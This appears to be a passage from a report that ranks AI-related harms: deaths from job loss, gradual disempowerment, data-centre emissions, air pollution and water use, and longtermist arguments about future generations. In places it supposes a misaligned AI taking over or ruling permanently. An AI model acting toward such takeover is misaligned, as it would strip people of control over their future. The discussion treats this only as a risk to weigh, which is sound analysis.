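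People can die as a result of losing their jobs. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, studied men in Pennsylvania who had lost long-held jobs. Their death rates were 50 to 100% higher than expected in the following year, and still 10 to 15% higher twenty years later. If ten million workers with a normal annual death rate of 4 in 1,000 lost their jobs, and that rate doubled, there would be 40,000 extra deaths in the first year. The total over two decades might reach a few hundred thousand. That would be terrible, but it is far fewer than the 31 million expected deaths implied by the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI.

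A ranking by deaths will therefore put unemployment well below misalignment on most estimates, but ranking by how many people suffer, or how soon, could easily reverse the order. Lost income may account for much of the 11% chance of catastrophe that Saeri and colleagues' panel gave for inequality and unemployment, and taxes and benefits can reduce that loss. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) calls for a wealth tax and a basic income if AI replaces most labour. Whether people could still get such laws passed depends on how much power they have.

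### When nobody needs people's work

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors, lorries and cars had spread. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1983 that the need for human labour could decline in the same way. But people, unlike horses, have votes, property and lawyers, so the comparison is worrying only if these would fail to protect them.

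*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could well lose influence step by step as economies, states and cultures stop needing them. People influence large institutions partly through deliberate controls, such as voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions can't work without them. A government that ruins its workforce, for example, loses tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both kinds of influence as it replaces people, without anyone planning it. This could happen even if nobody seized power and every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

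They discuss three systems.

| System | Why it needs people today | What could change | How the change could spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers, who then spend their wages on things people want | Income goes to whoever owns AI, and firms sell more to one another | Rich AI firms influence elections, laws and the media |
| Culture | People create ideas, choose among them and pass them on | AI produces most news, entertainment and conversation, and what holds attention spreads even if it harms people | Citizens find it harder to notice that they are losing power, or to organise |
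| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials, police and soldiers | Taxes come from AI firms, and machines do the state's work | Laws favour AI firms over citizens |

The last column matters most, because people can usually repair one failing system by using the others. When factory owners treated workers badly in the nineteenth century, newspapers and novels made the public angry, and parliaments passed factory laws. Such repair is much harder if all three systems fail at once.

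In a hypothetical country, AI firms pay most of the taxes. Ministers listen to these firms first because the firms could move their data centres abroad, and they relax a rule requiring human editors at news companies. Citizens then get most of their news from AI systems run by the same firms. When someone proposes a higher tax on AI, voters come across only sincere arguments that the country would lose its prosperity. The proposal fails, and the firms have more money when the next one comes. No one in this example acts maliciously, and each decision might look sensible at the time.

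### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025) make a narrower argument about incentives in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, which compares AI with oil. In some countries rich in oil or minerals, rulers get their money from a few wells or mines and have little reason to educate people, keep them healthy or listen to them. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per head after it found oil in the 1990s, but much of its population stayed poor, and the president who took power in 1979 is still in office. Drago and Laine fear that AI could have the same effect in every country, because governments and companies could earn their money from machines and would no longer gain by investing in people.

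They expect companies to replace new recruits with AI first, then their supervisors, and finally much of senior management. The gap in the payroll data is consistent with the first step, but also with several other explanations. It also suggests how redundancy could become hard to undo. A law firm that hires no trainees for fifteen years, for example, will have few experienced lawyers left who could take the work back from its AI.

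The United States government depends heavily on workers. More than four fifths of federal revenue comes from individual income and payroll taxes, and most of that is tax on wages. If wages collapsed, the government would have to tax AI firms or their owners instead, and would then depend on them.

Political scientists disagree about how much harm oil does to democracy. Michael Ross has argued that oil has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no such effect when they followed countries over a much longer period. If oil does little damage, the comparison is much weaker.

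Norway is the usual counterexample, which Drago and Laine also discuss. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it put the oil money into a fund for the whole population. But its government still needs Norwegians to teach, build, nurse and pay taxes. Norway is therefore good evidence that strong institutions can survive sudden wealth, but much weaker evidence that they can survive when citizens become economically useless.

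### Sudden and slow catastrophes

Most discussion of existential risk assumes a sudden disaster, such as an AI takeover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived. In her main example, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights and trust make one another worse.

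Many small harms can add up to an existential catastrophe only if they do damage faster than societies can repair it. Suppose a country starts with 100 points of resilience and each crisis removes 10. If it regains all 10 before the next crisis, it can withstand such crises indefinitely. If it regains only 7, it runs out after about thirty crises. Anyone who claims that job loss, disinformation and surveillance are together an existential risk therefore has to show that they do damage faster than it can be repaired. Kasirzadeh's distinction identifies an easily overlooked kind of risk, but it doesn't show how likely that risk is.

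Gradual disempowerment is an accumulative risk, but it needs no final shock. People could find one day that votes, strikes and boycotts no longer change anything important. Work on misaligned AI may do little to prevent this, because the danger remains even if every AI system is obedient.

### Would people keep control?

Retired people are a good reason to doubt that power depends on work. They produce little that a government can tax, yet democracies spend enormous sums on them, largely because they vote. If the same were true of everyone, people whose work was no longer needed might still receive generous public support for decades.

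But today's pensioners live among workers. A government that cancelled pensions would anger employees who expect one later and people who would have to support their parents, including its own police officers and soldiers. The way pensioners are treated today therefore doesn't show how a government would treat them if everyone were a pensioner and machines did the policing. Voting would still matter as long as officials, or the machines that replaced them, carried out what voters decided.

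Ownership might protect people better than work does. Someone with shares in AI companies would grow richer as machines took over jobs, and could use the money to hire lawyers, fund campaigns or buy influence. But the richest tenth of American households own close to nine tenths of all shares held by households. Without redistribution, ownership would protect a minority and leave everyone else dependent on that minority. Kaushik Basu, an economist at Cornell University, proposed in Mint a special tax on the wealth of the very rich, with the proceeds going to people on low incomes. He thinks that without it, a handful of rich people with powerful AI could end democracy. The tax would help against a slow loss of influence as well as a deliberate seizure of power. A tax that gave people shares would probably help more than one that gave them benefits, because a government can cancel benefits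 more easily than it can take away property.

Laws could preserve human control directly, for example by requiring a person to approve every military strike or by forbidding AI systems to own companies. Such rules cost money, though, and put whoever follows them at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One lets AI run everything and grows by 20% a year, while the other insists on human approval and grows by 10%. After thirty years, the first firm is nearly fourteen times as large as the second. Human control therefore declines as the more cautious firm falls behind, even if the first firm's owners wanted only growth.

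A law that binds every firm in a country removes this pressure among them, just as child labour laws stopped employers who refused to hire children from losing out to those who did. But the same pressure exists between countries, and there is no world parliament to pass such a law. A government may decide that keeping human generals is too dangerous if its enemy has replaced them. An international agreement could help, but countries would have to trust one another or find a way to check compliance.

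AI might also help people keep control. If each citizen had a capable and loyal AI adviser, it could warn them when a proposed law would slowly take away their influence. This is probably the most hopeful part of the case against gradual disempowerment, because people have rarely had good advice about slow political change. Good advice wouldn't remove the competition between firms or states, though, so people might understand why they were losing influence and still be unable to stop it.

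Voters, owners and courts seem likely to slow the process a great deal, at least in countries where they are strong today. They seem less likely to keep doing so for centuries if people contributed almost nothing. The argument for gradual disempowerment is therefore more persuasive in showing that people would be under pressure to lose power than in showing how much they would eventually lose.

### When labour harm becomes existential

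A country can recover from even a very severe jobs crisis if people still control the institutions that could end it. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, and the country recovered. But recovery can be very slow. In Britain, output per worker grew for decades in the early nineteenth century while real wages barely rose. Many workers died before people like them shared in the gains, so they never recovered their losses, although the country eventually did.

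Mass unemployment can also help bring dictators to power, as it helped the Nazis in Germany in 1933. If AI caused mass unemployment, desperate voters might elect a leader who promised to restore jobs and then used AI to stay in office permanently. Job loss would then be one cause of an existential catastrophe, so preventing it would also reduce that risk.

Redundancy becomes existential only when people lose control of their institutions and can't regain it. This can happen even if nobody starves. People who live on generous payments from an AI-run economy have lost little power if they can still vote to change who owns it or to shut down parts of it, and can expect officials to obey. Humanity has permanently lost the ability to choose its future if elections continue but can't change what the AI-run companies and ministries do, and people no longer have the skills or force to replace them.

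A country could probably reverse the change while it still had human engineers, officials and soldiers, and a healthy public debate. It would find this much harder a generation later, when the last people who had run a power grid or a tax office had retired. The point of no return might be hard to see, because a society close to it could look much the same as one far from it. That is a good reason to act early, but it also makes the claim difficult to test.

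Estimating this risk requires at least three probabilities. As an invented example, suppose there is a 40% chance that AI makes most human work unnecessary this century, a 25% chance that people then lose control of their institutions, and a 30% chance that they never regain it. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance of an existential catastrophe by this route. Employment data helps only with the first probability. If unemployment reached 20% next year, someone who had estimated 40% should raise that estimate considerably, but would need separate evidence about elections, ownership and law before changing the other two.

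## Estimating the environmental damage

AI already damages the environment, and researchers can measure or model much of this damage, unlike the damage from a takeover or a permanent dictatorship. Data centres use as much electricity as a large country, along with water, land and minerals, and some pollute the air for people nearby. The most far-reaching worry is that if AI makes the world economy grow much faster, it could speed up mining, manufacturing and fuel-burning while the planet is already warming.

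### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures reported in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. (One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, enough to power nearly 100,000 American homes for a year.) Consumption rose by 17% to 485 TWh in 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects about 950 TWh for 2030, or 3% of world demand. Despite huge new investments, that forecast has barely changed from the 945 TWh the IEA projected a year earlier, partly because shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections are slowing construction.

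These figures cover all data centres, including those that stream films and store email, so attributing all 950 TWh to AI would overstate its part. AI used an estimated 15–20% of data centres' electricity in 2024, or about 62 to 83 TWh, according to VU Amsterdam's *AI’s hidden carbon and water footprint* (2025). Its share is growing. The IEA found that electricity consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025 and expects it to triple by 2030.

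Ordinary chatbot questions account for very little of the electricity data centres use. ChatGPT answers around 2.5 billion prompts a day, which takes roughly 0.4 TWh a year, according to UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), a press release about a United Nations University report. That is less than 0.1% of the total. But generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a text answer. The energy needed for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet total use keeps rising because people use AI more often and for more demanding work as it gets cheaper, which economists call the rebound effect.

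Demand is also geographically concentrated, which the global share does not show. Data centres take about 20% of metered electricity in Ireland and 25% in Virginia, according to *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025). Ireland's grid operator has paused new data centre approvals around Dublin until 2028.

### Carbon, water and land

United Nations University researchers estimate that data centres' electricity use caused 189 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025 and will cause 399 million tonnes in 2030, according to AP's *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centers* (2026). The International Energy Agency expects lower emissions, about 350 million tonnes in 2035. Humanity emits roughly 42 billion tonnes a year, so even 399 million tonnes is just under 1% of the total. In *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (2025), the data scientist Alex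 de Vries-Gao estimated that AI alone caused between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes in 2025. The range is wide because technology companies don't publish the data needed to narrow it.

Water figures are easy to misread because some count all the water a site takes and others count only its consumption, the water it doesn't return. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, argues that consumption is what makes local shortages worse. It reports that Google's data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed about 4.9 billion litres of drinking water in 2024, as much as more than 40,000 Americans use at home.

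UNRIC gives a water footprint of 9.3 trillion litres for 2030, including the water needed to generate the electricity, and compares it with the basic household needs of 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa. The comparison is not very informative, because it allows each person only about 20 litres a day and because water saved in Iowa can't supply a village in Chad. The total is about 0.2% of the fresh water that people withdraw worldwide, so water use is not a global threat, though it is a serious problem in some dry places. The press release also mentions Uruguay, where a drought in 2023 made Montevideo's tap water unsafe while a data centre that would use a lot of water was being planned. The drought explains why residents objected, but the data centre hadn't been built and so didn't cause the shortage.

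Reducing one kind of damage can increase another. Replacing coal with bioenergy cuts the carbon from a unit of electricity by about 70% on average, but it uses over thirty times as much water and a hundred times as much land. AI equipment could also add as much as 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030. The world produced about 62 million tonnes in 2022.

### Gas turbines in Virginia and Memphis

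Companies that can't get a grid connection quickly sometimes build their own gas power plants. These release fine particles (PM2.5), which enter the lungs and bloodstream and raise the risk of heart disease, stroke and early death.

One of the best-documented cases is the Vantage data centre in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has a permit for eight gas turbines and 51 diesel generators. In *Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Vantage Data Center Facility*, Cork and Dominici (2026) estimate that the maximum emissions the permit allows would cause 3.4 to 6.5 extra deaths a year and $53–99 million in health damage. They modelled how the pollution would spread and react in the air and how much of it people would breathe, then used a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) model to estimate the resulting illness and deaths. The average increase in pollution in Loudoun County would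 be only 0.034 micrograms per cubic metre, but the pollution would reach millions of people.

The Piedmont Environmental Council, a campaign group, commissioned the study. The plant may never run at its full limit, and Cork says in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers* that researchers often lack good data on how much such plants run. The estimate is useful for judging the permit, but nobody has observed these deaths.

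University of Memphis scientists studied the first Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Their model predicted that PM2.5 would rise by about 1%, and satellite data showed no significant change after the site's turbines started, according to The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*. The area's air pollution already exceeded the national limit.

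That finding doesn't cover the turbines for xAI's later project, Colossus 2. A study led by Cork estimated that 41 permanent turbines planned in Southaven, Mississippi, would do $30–44 million of health damage a year, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026). The study also estimated that they would cause two or three early deaths a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Natural gas power grab for Musk AI data center in Memphis*. The law center commissioned the study and is suing xAI. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* found in July 2026 that the company had also installed 59 turbines without federal air permits. xAI and Mississippi's regulators argue that these turbines are exempt because they are mobile and temporary. In October a court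 refused to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group.

One Southaven resident put up her own monitors, and over four months the PM2.5 around her house exceeded the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time. But as Scientific American notes, the monitors couldn't show how much of it came from the power plant.

*Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) used modelling to estimate how many early deaths were caused across the United States in 2023 by pollution from power stations that supplied data centres through the grid. It put the toll at 513 from PM2.5 and 137 from ozone. US data centres used about 176 TWh that year, which works out at nearly four deaths per TWh. At that rate, 950 TWh would cause about 3,500 deaths a year worldwide. Many countries have dirtier power stations and more people living near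 them, but even a rate ten times higher would mean about 35,000 deaths.

### How much warming the electricity causes

The United Nations University figures for 2030 imply about 0.42 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. Rounding to 0.4 kg, data centres using 950 TWh a year would emit 0.38 billion tonnes of CO2. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in its 2021 report on the physical science, estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. One year of data-centre emissions would therefore add about 0.00017 °C.

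| Assumptions | CO2 per year (billion tonnes) | Warming from one year's emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 950 TWh, 0.4 kg per kWh, central IPCC estimate | 0.38 | 0.00017 °C |
| Cleaner electricity (0.2 kg), low IPCC estimate | 0.19 | 0.00005 °C |
| All coal (1 kg), high IPCC estimate | 0.95 | 0.0006 °C |
| Ten times the electricity, 0.4 kg, central IPCC estimate | 3.8 | 0.0017 °C |
| All human emissions today, central IPCC estimate | 42 | 0.019 °C |

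Twenty years of emissions at the central figure would add about 0.003 °C of warming. That is too small to detect against normal variation in the weather, but it would still do harm because it would affect billions of people. In *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (2021), Daniel Bressler estimated that, on a path to about 4 °C of warming, every 4,434 tonnes of CO2 causes one extra death by 2100. At that rate, one year of data-centre emissions at the 2030 level would kill about 86,000 people. With stronger climate policy, his estimate of deaths per tonne falls by about half.

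This is much larger than the toll from air pollution, although it depends on uncertain assumptions about how people will adapt to heat. Such emissions would still take about 360 years to cause the 31 million expected deaths implied by the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI. Someone who puts that chance at only 0.01% should expect 820,000 deaths from extinction, about as many as ten years of data-centre emissions would cause, and so should rank environmental damage and misalignment close together.

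The calculation leaves out the emissions from making chips and mining their raw materials. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* cites research suggesting that these now exceed the emissions from running efficient data centres, so including them could more than double the total. The calculation also leaves out AI's effects on the rest of the economy.

### Faster growth and possible savings

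O'Neill and colleagues argue that AI could be catastrophic for the environment if it leads to explosive economic growth. They think more efficient technology wouldn't prevent this, because people spend the savings on producing and consuming more.

The IEA expects a much smaller effect. It estimates that economic growth caused by AI, mostly in rich countries and in services that need relatively little energy, could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. If emissions rose in proportion, a 4% rise would add about 1.5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, four times the direct emissions of data centres. But known uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. AI could therefore raise or lower total energy use. The savings are less certain than the data centres' demand, because they depend on thousands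 of firms changing how they work, and the IEA found that many energy companies lack the skills to do so.

The IEA's range doesn't include the explosive growth that worries O'Neill and colleagues. If AI doubled the world's emissions from fossil fuels, adding another 38 billion tonnes a year, it would cause about 0.34 °C of extra warming in twenty years, a hundred times the direct effect of data centres. This could happen if governments let new industries burn whatever fuel was cheapest, though AI able to transform the economy that fast could presumably also help to build clean power stations. Such AI would also be the kind that could most plausibly take over or help someone seize power. The risk from misalignment is therefore likely to be high too in a future where AI's environmental damage is at its worst, so this scenario raises the environment's rank less than it first seems to.

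### Could climate change end humanity?

If climate change could itself cause an existential catastrophe, even a small contribution from AI might matter a great deal.

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues made a strong case for taking catastrophic climate change seriously. They argued that researchers had neglected warming of 3 °C or more, and that famine, extreme weather, war and disease could make one another worse until societies collapsed. Such warming is plausible, since the United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C by 2100, and the climate could be more sensitive than the central estimates suggest. A world with failing harvests and hundreds of millions of refugees might also handle pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI badly.

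It is hard to see how warming could kill everyone. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that it would take about 11 or 12 °C of warming for heat and humidity to make the places where most people now live uninhabitable, at least for part of the year. Cooler regions would still be habitable. Warming also takes decades, which gives survivors time to move and change their crops. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change in the next century at about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for misaligned AI. Both figures are his own judgements, and his figure for AI is higher than many experts', but few researchers who have studied the question think extinction from warming is likely.

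A permanent collapse with some survivors is harder to rule out than extinction. Still, societies have recovered from enormous losses before, including the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population.

Millions of deaths would be reason enough to act urgently on climate change, but the risk of extinction matters when comparing it with misalignment. Suppose climate change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone and data centres cause 1% of the emissions responsible. If the risk rises in proportion to emissions, data centres add a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, or 82,000 expected deaths. The last tonnes emitted may be more dangerous than the first, because damage grows faster than temperature. Multiplying by ten to allow for this gives 820,000 expected deaths, still far below 31 million.

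### Why experts gave a 12% chance of catastrophe

These figures seem hard to reconcile with the Delphi panel's 12% chance that environmental harm from AI will be catastrophic by late 2030, even with pragmatic mitigations. The most likely explanation is that losses above $100 billion count as catastrophic on the panel's scale.

The EPA estimated in 2023 that each tonne of CO2 does about $190 of damage over its lifetime. If data centres' emissions rise steadily from 189 million tonnes in 2025 to 399 million in 2030, data centres will emit about 1.6 billion tonnes from 2026 to 2030, causing about $300 billion of damage. If AI's emissions start within de Vries-Gao's range and triple by 2030, AI alone would cause roughly $70–170 billion of damage. An expert who reasoned this way could think the damage is more likely than not to cross the threshold, even without expecting any dramatic event.

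Most of this damage would come after 2030, though, so an expert who counted only harm within the five years would reach a much lower figure. An expert who thought about deaths would too, because even 35,000 air-pollution deaths a year would total 175,000 in five years, well short of a million. An average of 12% could easily come from a few high answers based on money and many low answers based on deaths.

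Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one area of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easier to quantify. They didn't ask which area each expert had in mind, so this explanation remains a guess. Some experts may have feared ecological collapse. One said mitigations would not help much because large models and their infrastructure will go on using energy and straining resources.

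### Harm that is already happening, and who bears it

Only part of the environmental harm is certain. Data centres' electricity use can be metered, but the resulting deaths have to be estimated with models. Critics often argue that environmental damage is certain while extinction is speculative, but expected loss already accounts for differences in probability.

More importantly, the people who suffer the damage are often not the people who benefit. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, argued in its *Comment on Draft Clean Air Act Prevention of Significant Deterioration Construction Permit* that the people of Southaven and Memphis would be exposed to the turbines' pollution without benefiting from the project.

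Reuters found that the communities nearby are predominantly Black and already have high rates of lung disease. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), the United Nations University report, describes a similar inequality between countries. Two countries hold about 90% of the world's specialised AI computing capacity, while much of the mining takes place in poorer places, where much of the electronic waste also ends up.

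Data centres can also affect people who live far from them. Chen and colleagues found that the pollution from grid electricity was worst in the Midwest, where coal plants supply some of the extra power. People there may not know that a data centre in another state is affecting their air, and they have no say in its permit.

A ranking by expected deaths does not account for this unfairness. Suppose two power plants each cause three deaths a year, one among people who share in the profits and the other among people who get nothing. Most people would think the second plant worse and say its owner owes the neighbours cleaner equipment or compensation. That obligation holds even if another danger is a thousand times larger. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, goes further and calls talk of existential risk a convenient way to avoid such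 harms.

The risk of extinction from misalignment is unfair too, so unfairness alone isn't enough to rank environmental damage above it. A farmer in Chad who has never used AI would die along with everyone else, and nobody has asked the farmer whether the risk is worth taking.

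## Deciding how much future generations count

So far this report has counted only people alive now, so the worst outcome has been the loss of 8.2 billion lives. Extinction would also prevent every later life, and a dictatorship that never fell would rule people for thousands of generations. Longtermists, who believe that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, think these later generations should weigh heavily in any ranking. If they are right, permanent harms are enormously worse than temporary ones.

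### A hundred million lives from a tiny change in risk

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that an advanced civilisation could support people with the energy that stars now radiate into empty space. He calculated that even if each star supported only ten billion biological humans, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies.

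Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years in settling them would lose about 1% of what a civilisation could have had in a billion years, while extinction would lose all of it. For someone who wants as many good lives as possible, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

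Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) makes a similar argument without assuming space travel. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a hundred years, there is room for 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) future lives. Even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction then has a very large expected value.

```
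One millionth of one percentage point  =  0.000001 × 0.01  =  10⁻⁸
10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ future lives  =  10⁸  =  100 million expected lives
```

If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million saves 100 million lives in expectation. Nobody could ever identify those 100 million people, because the figure is an average over two outcomes: a 1 in 100 million chance that the cut makes the difference between 10¹⁶ lives and none, and a much larger chance that it changes nothing.

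*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that the most important feature of our actions today is their impact on the far future, meaning everything more than about a century away. The paper compares several ways to spend $100, using three estimates of how many people will ever live. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about a million years. The higher ones allow for some chance that people settle other planets or that conscious computer programs exist.

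| Use of $100 | Expected lives saved if 10¹⁴ are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets against malaria (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making superintelligence safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Only AI safety, in the last row, beats bednets on every estimate. This result depends on two guesses, that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard quantitative evidence for such figures. But even with only 10¹⁴ future lives, AI safety would still match bednets if the product of the two guesses were 4,000 times too high.

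### Which harms last long enough

Greaves and MacAskill apply the argument to any "persistent state", their term for lock-in, and not only to extinction. Rule by a misaligned superintelligence could be such a state, and so could rule by a dictator who hands control to an AI with the same ideology before he dies.

The table uses Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives and invented losses to compare permanent and temporary harms.

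| Outcome | What people lose | Equivalent in whole lives |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, with nothing after humans | Every future life | 10,000 trillion |
| Tyranny that never ends | Half the value of every future life | 5,000 trillion |
| Tyranny that lasts one lifetime | Half the value of 8.2 billion lives | 4.1 billion |
| Job slump that lasts one generation | A tenth of the value of 500 million lives | 50 million |

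Lasting tyranny is a risk comparable to extinction here. A 1% chance of it counts for 50 trillion lives, about 12,000 times as much as a worldwide tyranny that is certain to happen but ends when its subjects die. If life under the regime were worse than no life at all, lasting tyranny would rank above extinction.

The job slump counts for almost nothing unless it makes something permanent more likely. If it raised the chance of endless tyranny by a hundredth of a percentage point, this would add harm equivalent to the loss of 500 billion lives, ten thousand times the slump's direct harm. A longtermist could therefore have good reason to fund retraining, mostly because of its effect on who wins the next election. Environmental damage that people and nature can recover from also counts for little unless it makes something permanent more likely. Gradual disempowerment counts in full if people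 never regain control.

### What if AI builds the civilisation?

Longtermists used to worry mainly about events that would kill everyone. In an online discussion in 2026, MacAskill argued that other events matter more. He gave an under 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and an over 50% chance that an event by then will meaningfully change the long-run value of civilisation.

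His first figure is low because human extinction wouldn't be enough to cause that outcome. If a pandemic killed everyone, he thinks, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while Earth was still habitable. After an AI takeover, AI would spread through space whether or not any humans survived. On this view, there will almost certainly be a future to guide, and the purpose of AI safety is to decide who guides it.

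The two percentages measure different things. The 50% includes changes for the better, so it shows how much there is to influence, and MacAskill accepts that nobody could predict some of these changes. But even if the average change were only 4% of the future's value, a 50% chance of it would count for 2%, at least twice as much as a less than 1% chance of losing all of that value.

A future run by AI might contain many lives that matter morally. Greaves and MacAskill point out that instrumental convergence would give a superintelligence a reason to settle other star systems, where it might want an enormous workforce. The workers could themselves be AI systems, and if they were conscious, their lives would matter morally and could go well or badly.

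Yudkowsky disagrees. His 2009 essay *Value Is Fragile* argued that a future whose goals were not derived in detail from human values would contain almost nothing of worth. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) described a related possibility, an economy of extraordinary machines with no conscious beings to enjoy it. Another participant in the 2026 discussion thought that an AI takeover would most likely end in human extinction, but this matters less to MacAskill's argument because the AI would expand into space anyway.

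The disagreement can change a ranking even when everyone accepts the same probabilities. Carlsmith's original estimate for a permanent loss of power to AI was 5%. If an AI civilisation would be worthless, this risk lowers the future's expected value by 5%. If it would be 90% as good as a human one, the loss is 0.5%, the same as for a 1% chance of endless tyranny in the table above. Modern AI learns from human writing, which makes wholly alien values somewhat less likely, but that isn't evidence that it feels anything, so confidence in either view of an AI civilisation's worth seems premature.

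### A future that may be short

Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that AI will seek catastrophic amounts of power, also objects to the argument from numbers. In *High risk, low reward* he accepts that future people count as much as present ones, but he points out that humanity has to survive every later century as well as this one.

His simplest model gives each century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. An action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged.

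```
Value of the whole future:       v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …  =  v(1 − r)/r
Value if we survive this century:    v + v(1 − r)/r  =  v/r
Extra chance of surviving it:        r − (1 − f)r  =  fr
Value of the action:                 fr × v/r  =  fv
```

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20% in every century, halving it for this one adds ten percentage points to our chance of surviving to a future worth five centuries of human life. If the risk is 2%, halving it adds one percentage point to our chance of a future worth fifty centuries. Either way, the gain is worth half a century. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century, so a very dangerous present does not strengthen the longtermist case.

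In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad begins a series on inflated estimates with Bostrom's 2013 calculation that a tiny cut in existential risk would save 100 million expected lives. With Bostrom's figure of a billion lives per century and a 20% existential risk in each century, the same cut saves 50. For humanity to have even a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to average about 1 in 14 million per century.

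More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. If each century's value grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of that number, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times the first, the same cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If value doesn't grow but someone could cut the risk by a tenth in every century, the gain would be five ninths of the present century's value.

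Thorstad's model also reduces the weight of lasting tyranny, because no regime is likely to last for millions of years if civilisation has a 20% chance of ending each century. But fv, a tenth of the value of a century in which billions of people live, is still a huge amount of good. It could easily justify a large alignment programme, although it no longer automatically outweighs everything else.

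### Would the danger ever pass?

Longtermists can answer that the present danger is temporary. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, a civilisation is at great risk for a while after it invents powerful technology, but is fairly safe if it survives that period. The future could then be very long, so surviving this century would be worth far more.

The model in *High risk, low reward* supports this reply only if the perils end soon and later risk is very low. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is 20% per century during the perils.

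| Length of the perils | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 centuries of value | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

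Thorstad doubts that the perils will end soon. Sagan hoped humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how. Uniting all countries, for instance, might make governments care up to twenty times more about existential risk, which is well short of what longtermists need. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad replies that new technology drives most of the risk, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Settling Mars would help against asteroids, but much less against a hostile superintelligence that could follow people there.

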